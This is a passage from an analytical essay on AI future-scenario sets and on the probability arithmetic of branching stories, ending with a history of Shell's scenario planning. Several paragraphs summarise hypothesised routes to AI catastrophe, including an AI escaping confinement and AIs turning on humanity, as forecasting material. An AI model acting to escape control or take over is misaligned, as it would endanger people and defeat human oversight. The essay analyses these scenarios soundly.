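The Foresight Institute also worked with Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts, to publish questions about important milestones in the pathways. Forecasters can estimate the probability of a milestone and later check whether it happened. That probability does not apply to the whole pathway, since the milestone can occur in many other futures, but the questions let readers test parts of a story that they could otherwise judge only by how plausible it sounds.

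### Comparing the sets

| | Centre for Future Generations | Government Office for Science, 2026 | Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | AI Pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Five, with two endings each | Five | Four, with two variants each | Two |
| What varies | Pace and concentration of AI development, plus other factors from a list of nine | Six scored uncertainties | Pace of progress; variants change particular abilities | Route to a good future: controllable tools or decentralised defence |
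| What stays fixed | Each story's opening and assumptions; no arms race without automated AI research | No British policy response; higher capability generally brings higher adoption | Relative progress of different abilities in the main four | A positive direction |
| Probabilities | None | None | None, but a summary of experts' expectations | None for the pathways; forecasting questions on milestones |
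| Intended use | Testing policies and finding decision points | Testing and developing policies across government | A baseline for policy discussion | Discussing and criticising desirable futures |

These sets share some contributors and advisers. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used the projections from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for computing power. Hamish Hobbs, first author of the OECD paper, contributed to the centre's set and advised the Government Office for Science, as Korinek did. Agreement between the sets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

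### What a grid leaves out

The Centre for Future Generations presents its five stories on two axes, the pace of progress and the concentration of control, which guarantees that the stories contrast on both. Covering all four combinations with five stories leaves three combinations with only one story each, and that story has to represent everything that could happen in that combination. Big AI is the only story that combines gradual progress with concentrated control, and in it a few private companies hold the control. No story covers gradual progress with a government in charge. Big AI also fits its combination only loosely, because the centre defines centralised development as control by a single dominant actor.

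Adding axes makes the gaps in a scenario set easier to see but does not fill them. Six factors with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations, and the British set shows five of them. Take-Off is its only story with the highest capability, and it has the lowest security score. The set therefore has no story in which AI progress takes off while the systems remain safe. "AI on a Knife Edge", the main forerunner of Take-Off in the 2023 set, scored 4 for safety, but the office lowered this to 1 when it merged the story with another.

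Capability and adoption also rise together in the British set. The three stories with a capability score of 3 or more all score 4 or 5 for adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that restricted access or persistent legal and cultural barriers could slow the spread of very capable AI and so limit job displacement, but none of its stories shows this.

Open models are another example. Security is weak in the British story with the widest access to frontier AI, and the Centre for Future Generations left out the case where powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. An official who read only those two sets could conclude that wide access necessarily brings serious harm. In the d/acc pathway, by contrast, decentralised technology is part of the defence. That view may be too optimistic, but readers will find little in the other two sets to help them judge.

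The makers accept such gaps because readers have limited time. The Centre for Future Generations capped its set at ten to avoid overwhelming people, and acknowledges that grouping the combinations removed some nuances. It presents its method as a practical record, not as an academic framework that others must follow. The British office says the real future could mix its stories or move from one to another, and it encourages departments to write more detailed versions for their own fields.

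The Government Office for Science describes how the Department of Health and Social Care used three of the office's scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The department assumed as a baseline that AI would be highly capable. It reasoned that the important question for health and care was how the country would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It left out both scenarios in which AI progress slows, so the people it consulted worked with a narrower range of futures than the office had published.

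## What a set of stories can say about probabilities

None of the scenario sets described so far assigns probabilities to its stories. Even so, the rules of probability limit how much of the range of possible futures a few stories can cover, as a small example shows.

### Ten steps at 80 percent

A hypothetical ten-step story, published at the start of 2027, begins with an American company becoming the first to automate AI research and ends with the American and Chinese governments signing a treaty that limits AI. If a forecaster gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7 percent. At 90 percent a step, it would be about 35 percent.

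The forecaster finds every step likely but still expects the story to go wrong somewhere. The story can still be a reasonable choice, because even the most probable story available can have almost nine chances in ten of being wrong. If each step has one alternative, and the odds at later steps stay the same whichever way the earlier ones go, the next most likely paths have a chance of only 2.7 percent each.

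Now the writer divides step ten into two endings, one in which the treaty holds and one in which it collapses and a catastrophe follows. The forecaster thinks that a treaty, once signed, has a 40 percent chance of collapsing, so the first ending has a probability of 6.4 percent and the second 4.3 percent. These add up to the same 10.7 percent as before, so the two stories together cover no more of the future than the original one did.

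The writer could also add an ending in which the governments fail to sign anything, which covers another 2.7 percent. The two endings together cover 13.4 percent (0.8⁹), the chance of the nine steps they share, so adding more endings can't raise the total. A story with a different opening, in which a Chinese company automates AI research first and the other nine steps go as before, also adds 2.7 percent. But futures in which a Chinese company is first have a 20 percent chance in total, so more stories with that opening could cover much more.

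| Where a future departs from the story | Probability |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 20.0% |
| Steps 2 to 4 | 39.0% |
| Steps 5 to 9 | 27.5% |
| Step 10 | 2.7% |
| It follows the story throughout | 10.7% |

Futures that depart from the main story within the first four steps hold about 59 percent of the probability, and a writer who branches only at the end leaves them all out. *AI 2027* branches late in this sense.

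The example also shows how little two endings imply about the chance of an outcome. The forecaster gives a 4.3 percent chance to the ending that contains a catastrophe and 6.4 percent to the one that does not. On those numbers, the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 4.3 to 93.6 percent, depending on futures that the writer has not described.

### A story set at the most likely date

The invented story needs a date for step one. Forecasts of when a new technology will arrive are usually lopsided: it can't arrive in the past, it may come soon, and it may take decades. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose the forecaster's median wait for automated AI research, whoever achieves it, is six years from the start of 2027, and that σ, the width of the bell curve, is 0.8. Then:

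- the mode is 6 × e^(−σ²), or about 3.2 years, which is early 2030
- the median is 6 years, which is the start of 2033
- the mean is 6 × e^(σ²/2), or about 8.3 years, which is spring 2035

A writer who sets the story at the most likely date will choose early 2030, almost three years before the median. The chance that automation arrives by then is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of −σ, about 21 percent, so the forecaster gives a 79 percent chance that the story's date is too early.

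Greater uncertainty widens the gap. With the same median and a σ of 1.2, the mode is only 1.4 years away, and the chance of automation by that date is about 12 percent. A forecaster who became less certain but kept the same median would have to write a story that happens sooner.

Kokotajlo and Lifland likewise set *AI 2027* near their mode. One co-author wrote in an online discussion that the scenario's pace was at about the 20th percentile of their own forecast, which had a median in the early 2030s. That is close to the invented forecaster's position.

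### Endings that differ in outcome but not in date

A rule from statistics, the law of total variance, separates the uncertainty that a set displays from the uncertainty that it hides. Let T be the date of automation and S the story that comes true. Then:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | S)] + Var(E[T | S])

The left side is the forecaster's total uncertainty about the date. On the right, the first term is the average uncertainty that remains within each story, and the second is the variation between the stories' average dates. Since a written story gives one date for each event, readers see only the variation between stories.

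In the invented example, the forecaster's distribution for the date of automation has a variance of about 61, or a standard deviation of 7.8 years. Both endings put automation in early 2030 because it happens before they branch. The variation between their dates is therefore zero, and readers see none of the forecaster's uncertainty about when automation will happen.

The opposite is true of the outcome. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the variance once the governments have signed the treaty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. All of it lies between the endings, because each ending settles whether a catastrophe happens. The two endings together therefore show all of the doubt about whether the treaty will hold, but none of the doubt about when the story begins.

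A story with a different opening helps show uncertainty about dates only if its writer also changes the date. Suppose automation arrives in 2030 in one story and in 2040 in the other, where a Chinese company comes first. If readers weight the two openings 80 to 20, the dates have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 10² = 16, or a standard deviation of four years, which is about half of the forecaster's real uncertainty. If the writer had dated both stories to 2030, the second would have added coverage but no spread in dates.

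### A story that stands for many similar futures

Scenario writers answer the objection about multiplying steps by saying that a story stands for a class of similar futures, and that nobody expects it to happen exactly as written. The co-author who put *AI 2027* at the 20th percentile conceded that both endings are very conjunctive and that the team was very likely wrong about their details. This co-author saw no way around the problem, because advanced AI is bound to bring some surprises. For example, the American government in the story works with OpenBrain through a particular type of defence contract, but Kokotajlo and Lifland write in the notes that they are "not at all confident" that this is the likeliest arrangement. They picked one to be concrete, and a future with a different contract would still belong to the class they had in mind.

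This reply can work. Suppose only four of the ten steps in the invented story matter and the other six have no bearing on them. The class of futures that contain those four steps has a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If the writer also requires automation to arrive between the start of 2029 and the end of 2031, a period that covers about a third of the forecaster's distribution, the probability falls to 13 percent, assuming the date doesn't affect the four steps.

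For such numbers to mean anything, the writer has to say in advance which features define the class. Otherwise readers can count almost any future as similar if they like the story, or reject one over a detail such as a contract if they don't. The defining features also have to be the ones that produce the conclusion. If the treaty in the invented story is possible only because an American company leads, "some company automates AI research" is too loose a description of step one, since it includes futures in which the treaty would be impossible. The probabilities of several classes can be added up only if the classes don't overlap, which rules out adding those of "an American company leads" and "the treaty collapses", since both can be true.

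A wider class of outcomes is more probable, but the story provides less information about it. If 41 percent is the chance of four broad developments, that figure doesn't apply to the dates, companies and conversations in the text. People tend to apply it to them anyway, because added detail can make a story feel more likely even though it lowers the story's probability.

### Many routes to catastrophe

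Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argued that AI catastrophe doesn't depend on the usual story of how it would happen, because "A or B or C could happen", and any one of them could be enough. In the usual story, researchers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, which then becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics sometimes dismiss stories of AI catastrophe because they contain so many steps, and Sotala agreed that this one is very specific and has "lots of burdensome details".

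Sotala broke the usual story into parts and listed alternatives for each. An AI might escape, but its owners might also release it for profit or out of misplaced confidence, or keep it officially confined while following all its advice. It might need only one dangerous ability, such as skill at biological warfare, rather than superintelligence. It might never aim at world domination, and a failed or limited attack could still kill ten million people. He combined these alternatives into four example scenarios. In one, many fairly weak AIs expect to fail but turn on humanity early anyway, because each thinks its chances will be worse once a stronger rival has acted.

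Each of these examples combines several choices, so it is a conjunctive claim, and the examples together form a disjunction. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that real disasters usually mix the two forms. For example, A and B together would cause a disaster, and so would C alone.

In the invented example, the ending with the catastrophe has a chance of 4.3 percent. If we round this to 5 percent and assume nine other independent routes to catastrophe, each just as likely, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. With four routes in total it would be 18.5 percent, and with twenty, 64 percent. Someone can therefore think every particular story of catastrophe unlikely and still have good reason to worry.

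But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the world handles AI carelessly, and each route has a 21 percent chance of occurring if it does and a 1 percent chance if it doesn't. Each route still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the routes now tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is lower than if they were independent.

| How the ten 5 percent routes are related | Chance of at least one |
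|---|---|
| All occur or none does | 5% |
| They share a cause, a careless world | 26% |
| Independent | 40% |
| No two can occur together | 50% |

Adding the routes' probabilities gives the 50 percent in the last row, which is correct only if the routes are mutually exclusive. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humans and warned that they are not mutually exclusive. An AI that had acquired power gradually might later find a way to become far more powerful, so adding the probabilities of those two routes would count that future twice.

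Making one route less likely can make another more likely. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies, which makes misuse by outsiders harder but a dangerous concentration of power easier. Suppose each of these routes has a 5 percent chance and they are independent, so the chance of at least one is 9.8 percent. Restrictions that cut misuse to 2 percent would lower the total to 6.9 percent if nothing else changed. If they also raised the chance of concentrated power to 7 percent, the total would be 8.9 percent. An official who had read only the misuse story would expect the restrictions to lower the total by 2.9 percentage points, when they would lower it by only 0.9.

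Nate Soares of MIRI reached a disjunctive view of catastrophe in July 2022 by listing what has to go right for humanity to survive. Some leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AGI and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology. Failure at any of these could be enough for ruin, and Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent.

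If the ten steps of the invented story, each 80 percent likely, were requirements for survival, the chance of surviving would be 10.7 percent and the chance of ruin 89.3 percent. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whom EA Forum gives as the example of a conjunctive approach, instead treats catastrophe as the result of six conditions that must all hold. If each of those were 80 percent likely, the chance of ruin would be 26 percent. The same 80 percent per step leads to very different conclusions depending on whether the analyst treats survival or ruin as the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

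Soares knew that multiplying would exaggerate his case. He wrote that his factors "aren't totally disjunctive", since an excellent technical solution might make up for a badly run team, and that they are correlated, since a world able to solve one problem is probably better at solving the others. If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity proves so competent that each of the ten requirements has a 99 percent chance of being met, the chance of survival rises from 10.7 to 19 percent. Soares considered such competence unlikely and cited the American government's response to COVID. His estimate depends more on that judgement than on the length of his list. One commenter objected that he had left out other ways to be safe, such as AGI being further off than he thought, or a frightening accident that prompts a huge effort.

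### Many routes to safety

In *AI Survival Stories*, philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that any one of four conditions is enough for humanity to survive: science never produces extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals don't lead it to destroy us, or we can reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. They compare these conditions to slices of Swiss cheese, because a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice.

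Suppose each slice stops a disaster only 20 percent of the time. If the slices are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If the same pressures cause all four to fail together, it is 80 percent. Commercial competition might be one such pressure, because it makes a ban harder to agree on and oversight easier to skimp on.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue, however, that each slice has a serious weakness: AI is attracting a great deal of talent and money, a ban would need the whole world's agreement, powerful systems would compete with us for resources, and no safety mechanism is perfectly reliable. They conclude that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence. With four equal, independent slices, each would have to work about 68 percent of the time to bring the risk below 1 percent. Whether it is unreasonable to expect that depends on how serious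 one judges each weakness to be and on how independent the weaknesses are.

Writers of scenario sets can use several routes to the same outcome to narrow the range of its possible probability. If three catastrophe stories can't overlap and each has a 4.3 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is at least about 13 percent, while one of those stories alone would only put it at 4.3 percent or more. Three survival stories lower the upper limit in the same way, so a set needs both kinds of story to move both limits.

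### Shackle's potential surprise

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle thought probability was the wrong tool for the most important decisions. He set out an alternative in the 1940s and 1950s, and late in life he saw an "essential unity" between his ideas and scenario planning at Shell. James Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* proposes making that link the basis of the field.

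Shackle's first objection to probabilities was that they come from repetition, as when a gambler tosses a coin a thousand times and counts heads. Nobody can repeat a "crucial decision", such as whether to build a new weapons system, because making it changes the circumstances. Supporters of subjective probability reply that people can hold degrees of belief about single events. Shackle objected to these too, because the probabilities of rival outcomes have to sum to one. A person who thinks of a new outcome must therefore take some probability away from the others, even though nothing about them has changed.

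He proposed scoring each outcome by how surprised a person would be if it occurred, given how they see the world now. An outcome that seems perfectly possible scores zero, and one that seems impossible gets the highest score. Any number of rival outcomes can score zero, and adding another doesn't change the existing scores. The writer of the invented story could give zero to both endings and to the story in which a Chinese company comes first.

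People can allow for new outcomes by reserving some probability for "none of the above". In the invented example, 89.3 percent belongs to futures that the writer hasn't described. A new story with a 2.7 percent chance takes its share from there, and the two endings keep their 6.4 and 4.3 percent. Shackle answered that people who reserve a remainder only admit that their list may be incomplete. He is right that the remainder's size is hard to justify, since 89.3 percent is no more reliable than the ten guesses of 80 percent used to calculate it. But the remainder at least shows readers that most of the probability lies outside the endings described, which a row of zeros on the surprise scale doesn't show.

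A story with ten steps can also rate as perfectly possible on the surprise scale if each step does, even when the probability of all ten happening is small.

In Shackle's method for making decisions with the scale, people pick two "focus outcomes" for each option, the gain and the loss that most attract attention given their size and plausibility. They then compare the pairs. For an official considering the treaty in the invented example, the focus gain is a treaty that holds and the focus loss is the catastrophe after a collapse. A scenario with one hopeful and one terrible ending suits this method very well. The drawback is that the official could reach the same decision whether a signed treaty had a 40 percent or a 4 percent chance of collapsing, provided that neither outcome would come as a surprise.

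### Choosing stories for their differences

A set can also aim for variety alone. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that builds such sets automatically. An analyst specifies the actors, their goals, the possible events and the current situation, as well as the "drivers", the factors whose final values distinguish one future from another. The program searches every chain of events up to a chosen length. It discards chains in which the events don't connect or the actors have no reason for what they do, and returns one story for each reachable combination of driver values.

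Two futures count as similar exactly when their drivers end with the same values. The diversity of a set is the number of different combinations of these values, or zero if any two stories share one. The measure does not use probabilities, and the program does not rank the stories.

Which stories count as different then depends on the choice of drivers. If the only driver in the invented example is whether a treaty holds, the two endings count as different, and a story in which a Chinese company leads and the treaty holds adds nothing to the set. The same two endings count as one future if the only driver is which country leads. The program also leaves out any story in which all the drivers end as the organisation already expects. That is sensible when the aim is to challenge complacent managers, but it can remove the most likely future from the set.

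Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrated the method with a retrospective example starting on 1 January 2021 and covering China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war, which allows 32,768 combinations. With at most five events per story, the program found eight stories. Five pairs went to war in at least one story, and three of those wars had happened by the start of 2026: Russia with Ukraine, Iran with Israel, and Iran with the United States. None of the other ten pairs fought in that time.

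The result is less impressive than it looks, because the starting data already classed seven pairs as hostile or tense, including the three that went to war. Choosing five of the seven at random would catch all three wars 29 percent of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also picked the six countries after the wars, and counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. They offer the exercise as an illustration, not a standalone test. The set also missed the situation in June 2025, when all three wars were under way at once, because five events are too few to start three wars.

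They ran a similar exercise on four shipping routes, asking whether each would close, whether ships would divert and whether a manufacturer would have to stop production. The set for the Suez Canal included the long diversion that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages at Tesla, Volvo and other companies the following month, which would have taken more than five events to reach.

Some of the stories got the right ending for the wrong reason. In the Suez story, an accident blocks the canal and ships divert, but the real diversion followed attacks on ships in the Red Sea. In the Panama story, ships again avoid a blocked canal, by sailing round South America. In reality, a drought lowered the water, and the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, which the model did not include. Both stories matched what happened by the program's measure, but a company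 that had prepared for the Panama story would have been watching for an accident, not a drought.

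## Scenario planning at Shell

Abdelwahed and colleagues checked their stories against past events, and no company had relied on those stories. Shell's planners wrote for executives who had to decide how many refineries to build and how many tankers to order. Pierre Wack, an economist who led this work from 1971 to 1981, gives the fullest account of its early years. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes several scenario sets that interested managers but had little effect, and the redesign that followed.

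In 1965, Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a system that followed oil from the well to the petrol station and looked six years ahead. Because oil projects have long lead times, the company also commissioned studies that looked 15 years ahead or to 2000. These concluded that spare production capacity would soon run out, that sellers would have more bargaining power than buyers, and that the Gulf states would limit their output. If so, the Unified Planning Machinery would mislead its users, because it assumed that existing trends would continue.

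Wack's first experiment, at Shell's French company, was a grid of four scenarios. Natural gas would be either plentiful or scarce, and the French government would either keep the rules that limited Shell's market share or relax them. Each scenario had an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, and managers had no basis for choosing between them. Wack called scenarios of this kind "first-generation". He thought they helped planners ask better questions but were of little use for making decisions.

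### Separating the determined from the uncertain

Wack looked for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, people can expect flooding at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

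The planners looked for such elements in the oil market by asking what each producing country would want. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, at which point Iran would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. The oil companies were planning on Saudi Arabia producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985. That would earn the government more than it could usefully spend, and oil left in the ground would hold its value better than money in a bank. No country had both ample reserves and the ability to spend the income from them. Meanwhile, American oil production had peaked, and Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20 percent a year.

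The team concluded that a sharp price rise was coming whatever else happened, but its date, its size and the response of governments were uncertain.

This sorting reduces the number of futures a set has to cover, but it depends on the planners' judgement. Anything they class as predetermined appears in every scenario, like the shared opening of a branching scenario, so a mistake about it affects the whole set. Wack warned that errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning.

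### The scenarios that managers understood but did not use

The 1971 set had four scenarios. The first was "surprise-free", taken almost whole from the existing plans. In the other three, the producing countries tripled their tax on oil, economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power displaced some of the oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but top management could do nothing with them. Wack wrote that "So what!" was the usual reaction to such sets.

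He thought the managers could handle uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling. For those decisions they had geological theory, survey data, comparisons with similar rock structures, and familiar ways to spread the risk, but the scenarios gave them nothing equivalent.

In September 1972, Wack presented six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil shortage began around 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the companies. In the B family, supply somehow proved sufficient.

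| Scenario | What happens | Wack's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Shortage; private enterprise deals with it | The A family was the most likely outcome |
| A2 | Shortage; governments intervene | As A1 |
| A3 | Shortage; nobody solves it, and an energy crisis follows | As A1 |
| B1 | Ten years of low growth keep demand down | Implausible, since governments would pursue growth |
| B2 | Producers and consumers make concessions, and the world muddles through | Artificial; impossible to justify rationally |
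| B3 | Oil supply grows enough to meet demand | Would take three miracles |

B3 was close to what many managers already believed, and the planners wrote it to show how much that belief required. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30 percent chance that any one oil province would yield the necessary reserves, but only a very small chance that all of them would. With five independent provinces, for example, the chance would be 0.3⁵, or about a quarter of 1 percent. Producing countries would also have to be willing to deplete their oil to suit their customers. And because there would be no spare capacity left, B3 required that there be no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand.

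Critics of a scenario usually argue that it depends on too many steps. Wack made the same argument against his audience's own expectations. The B family of scenarios served mainly to discredit business as usual, so the six scenarios were not meant as equal possibilities.

The meetings were long and the managers were appreciative, but in the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what the managers had heard. He doesn't explain how he got that fraction, but he had little reason to understate it. He concluded that managers act on a mental model of the world, which he called their "microcosm", and that even a good document is useless unless it changes that model.

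For the 1973 scenarios, the planners made the price shock part of the main story and dropped the B family. They added two "phantom" scenarios. One delayed the shock by five years, roughly the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and the other by 15 years, roughly the time needed to pay it off. Managers could use these to estimate how much they would regret preparing too early. The planners also told each group what the shock would mean for its own work. Exploration managers would lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers would find themselves in a low-growth industry.

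Because managers had not used the earlier scenarios, Wack narrowed the set. The 1973 scenarios still varied in when the shock came and how governments responded, but no longer in whether it came. He wanted managers to reach one conclusion, and he used the other stories to lead them to it. That works well if the conclusion is right. Writers who want to convey a range of outcomes can't assume that Wack's methods will work for them.

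### How many scenarios, and of what kind

By 1985, Wack thought that six scenarios had been "far too many", and he regretted not giving them names that conveyed what drove each one. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of him, lists the rules that he drew from experience:

- Three scenarios along a single dimension tempt managers to treat the middle one as the most likely.
- One optimistic and one pessimistic scenario tempt them to "split the difference".
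- A set should never have more than four scenarios. The ideal is three: one based on existing thinking and two that describe different worlds.

*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that Shell's early sets had six or seven scenarios and that three were common by the mid-1970s, which tempted managers to choose a "middle way" as their best guess. From 1989, Shell normally wrote two because they were easier to use and remember. Wilkinson had worked on Shell's scenario team and Kupers had been an executive there. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the practice, as well as current and former top executives.

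The evidence for all these rules is what experienced people remember seeing in meetings. Wack, Wilkinson and Kupers do not report how many managers chose the middle scenario, or any comparison of similar groups that received either two or three scenarios. The rules are reasonable hypotheses, and later experiments have tested some related claims.

Shell's own sets help show when the rule about three should apply. The three scenarios of 1977 were "Carter Miracle", in which confidence returns, "Convalescence", in which recovery is slow, and "Relapse", in which inflation surges. They run from good to bad, with an obvious compromise in the middle. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) describes a later set of three that has no such middle. It starts from three things that societies want: efficiency, social cohesion and security. "Low Trust Globalization"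 combines efficiency with security, "Open Doors" efficiency with cohesion, and "Flags" cohesion with security. A manager would have had trouble finding a middle way among these, which suggests that placing scenarios on a single scale causes more of the trouble than having three of them.

A pair of scenarios has no middle option, but readers can still invent one. If the two scenarios put oil at $20 and $40, a manager can plan for $30. The two endings of *AI 2027* have no midpoint to plan for, but a reader can still assign each a 50 percent chance.

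Wack also wanted scenarios to describe "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world". By that standard, the endings of *AI 2027* are two outcomes in one world. The British government's five scenarios are closer to different worlds, but Wack would have allowed fewer than five.

Wack thought that the surprise-free scenario rarely comes true, but he considered it essential because managers who recognise none of their own expectations in a set of scenarios are likely to find the set threatening and reject it. *AI 2027* has no such scenario for a reader who expects AI to progress slowly. The British set includes "Slow Burn" for such a reader, and the Centre for Future Generations' set includes "Plateau".

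### The 1973 oil shock

In October 1973, after the Yom Kippur War broke out, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo in response to Western support for Israel. The price of crude oil rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks.

Shell's planners had described something like the 1973 oil shock before it happened. The anniversary book *40 Years of Shell Scenarios* quotes a 1972 warning of a sharp price rise "which may take place at any moment in the next few years". The journalist Art Kleiner reports in *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, that the planners spoke of as much as $10 a barrel when oil cost $2. They were less accurate about the date and the trigger, since the 1972 scenarios tied the shortage to the price negotiations due in 1975. But Wack's team had also said to expect political accidents in a tight market, and a war in the Middle East fits that description.

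It is harder to establish what executives did with the warning before October 1973. Wack says top management responded to the 1972 presentation by extending scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and by informally warning the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Kleiner adds that Shell started to restore "mundane frugalities" that it had lost during two decades of growth. Wack admits, however, that the embargo itself convinced the managers who still had doubts. Some of the change credited to the scenarios may therefore be a reaction to the embargo, which other oil companies experienced too.

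Shell's later claims go much further. Its book opens with the claim that the oil crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell. It also claims gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked for Shell, credit the scenario with a quick response that raised the company's profit margins to the top of its peer group. They add that Shell's market value was 35 percent below Exxon's in 1970 but 25 percent above it by the end of 1994.

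That comparison is weak evidence, because many other factors could have affected the outcome over 24 years. Wilkinson and Kupers report that top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s, and Kleiner lists costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s that the scenarios might have helped Shell avoid. Cornelius and colleagues also date the embargo to October 1974, a year late, which suggests they repeated a familiar company story without checking it closely.

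Shell's foresight was not unique either. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, notes that other oil companies also warned governments of imminent shortages. Kleiner writes that everybody in the industry knew change in the Arab world threatened the existing arrangements, but that nobody was prepared to act. Wilkinson and Kupers found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, and refer to the "mythology" around the 1970s oil crises. Their verdict deserves extra weight because both had worked for Shell and think highly of its scenarios.

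Historians disagree about how much the scenarios affected the business. Bretton Fosbrook, whose work Turnbull discusses, doubts that they changed Shell's operations and sees the method more as a product of business-school teaching. Turnbull attributes part of Wack's reputation to later promotion by Wack himself, his colleague Napier Collyns and Kleiner. But Turnbull, who worked from Wack's papers and British government records, maintains that the forecasts influenced the company and that the scenario method shaped the British government's response to the crisis.

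The historian Jenny Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) that Shell used the scenarios to influence how managers, governments and the public imagined the future of oil, at a time when producing countries were claiming control of their resources and environmentalists were warning of limits to growth. She also points out that economic historians on Shell's payroll wrote the company's official history. Turnbull gives the example of Shell encouraging consuming countries to save energy, partly because lower demand would weaken the case for nationalising oil. A sincere warning to governments could still serve the company's interests, so the fact that governments listened doesn't show that the scenarios were neutral.

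Wack's article supports the conclusion that Shell's planners had thought through a price shock in detail and that a minority of the company had started to prepare for one. It lacks two things needed to show that the scenarios made Shell money: a dated list of decisions that managers took because of them before October 1973, and a comparison with rivals that had similar warnings but no scenarios.

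### Four decades of changes

Scenario planning at Shell nearly ended at least three times, according to Wilkinson and Kupers. It was neglected in the 1980s. Kees van der Heijden, who took over the team in 1988, decided that planners had to interview Shell's leaders at length before writing anything. His successor, Joseph Jaworski, conducted more than 100 interviews of three or four hours each in his first six months. The planners wanted stories that addressed executives' real concerns without merely repeating what the executives already thought.

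According to Cornelius and colleagues, Shell focused on energy markets in the 1970s, broadened its analysis to politics and economics in the 1980s, and gave more attention to social trends and outside opinion in the 1990s. By the 2000s, Shell was also using its global scenarios to write narrower ones about particular countries and projects. Wilkinson and Kupers say that the narrower scenarios led to better decisions, but that the global ones did so "only indirectly."

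Wack disliked computer models, but his successors used them more and more. For the 2007 scenarios, the team built a model of the world's energy system. Over the next few years, the financial crisis, the American shale-gas boom and Germany's faster exit from nuclear power did not fit the model. However, the team had already used it to trace the effects of a deep recession, which helped them give executives credible recession scenarios within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008.

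Shell said that scenarios should be plausible, not probable, and Wilkinson and Kupers write that the company generally avoided preferring one scenario to another. They also write that a good future and a bad one make a poor pair because "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell". In the early years, Wack told his team to consider any scenario they couldn't logically rule out, until he found that this produced too many.

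In practice, people at Shell still judged some scenarios more likely or more desirable than others. Wack called the A family the most likely outcome in 1972 and treated the shock as certain in 1973. According to a summary of Beck's *Debate Over Alternate Scenarios Replaces Forecasts At Shell U.K.* (1984), management at the company's British arm began by choosing about three "most likely" scenarios. In 2008, Shell published "Scramble", in which countries compete for energy and neglect the climate, and "Blueprints", in which coalitions act earlier to cut emissions. Its chief executive publicly backed the outcomes of Blueprints, although some members of the scenario team thought the company should stay neutral.

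Cornelius and colleagues explain how a company can use scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Managers treat each scenario in turn as certain to happen and ask what they would do. This can bring up options they would otherwise miss, as Noah might never have considered building an ark if a flood had seemed a remote possibility. At Shell, managers also had to show that a proposed project was robust against all the global scenarios. This requirement works as long as some project can meet it. Cornelius and colleagues concede that no single strategy does best in every scenario, so a company needs a further rule, such as keeping its options open or betting on the most probable scenario, which requires judging how probable the scenarios are.

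### Readers without a planner in the room

Shell's planners interviewed the executives who would use their scenarios, presented to them for hours, watched how they reacted and rewrote the set. Turnbull recounts that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland also planned to frustrate senior executives for four or five days, until tension reached breaking point, because they believed this would open the executives' minds to the scenarios' logic.

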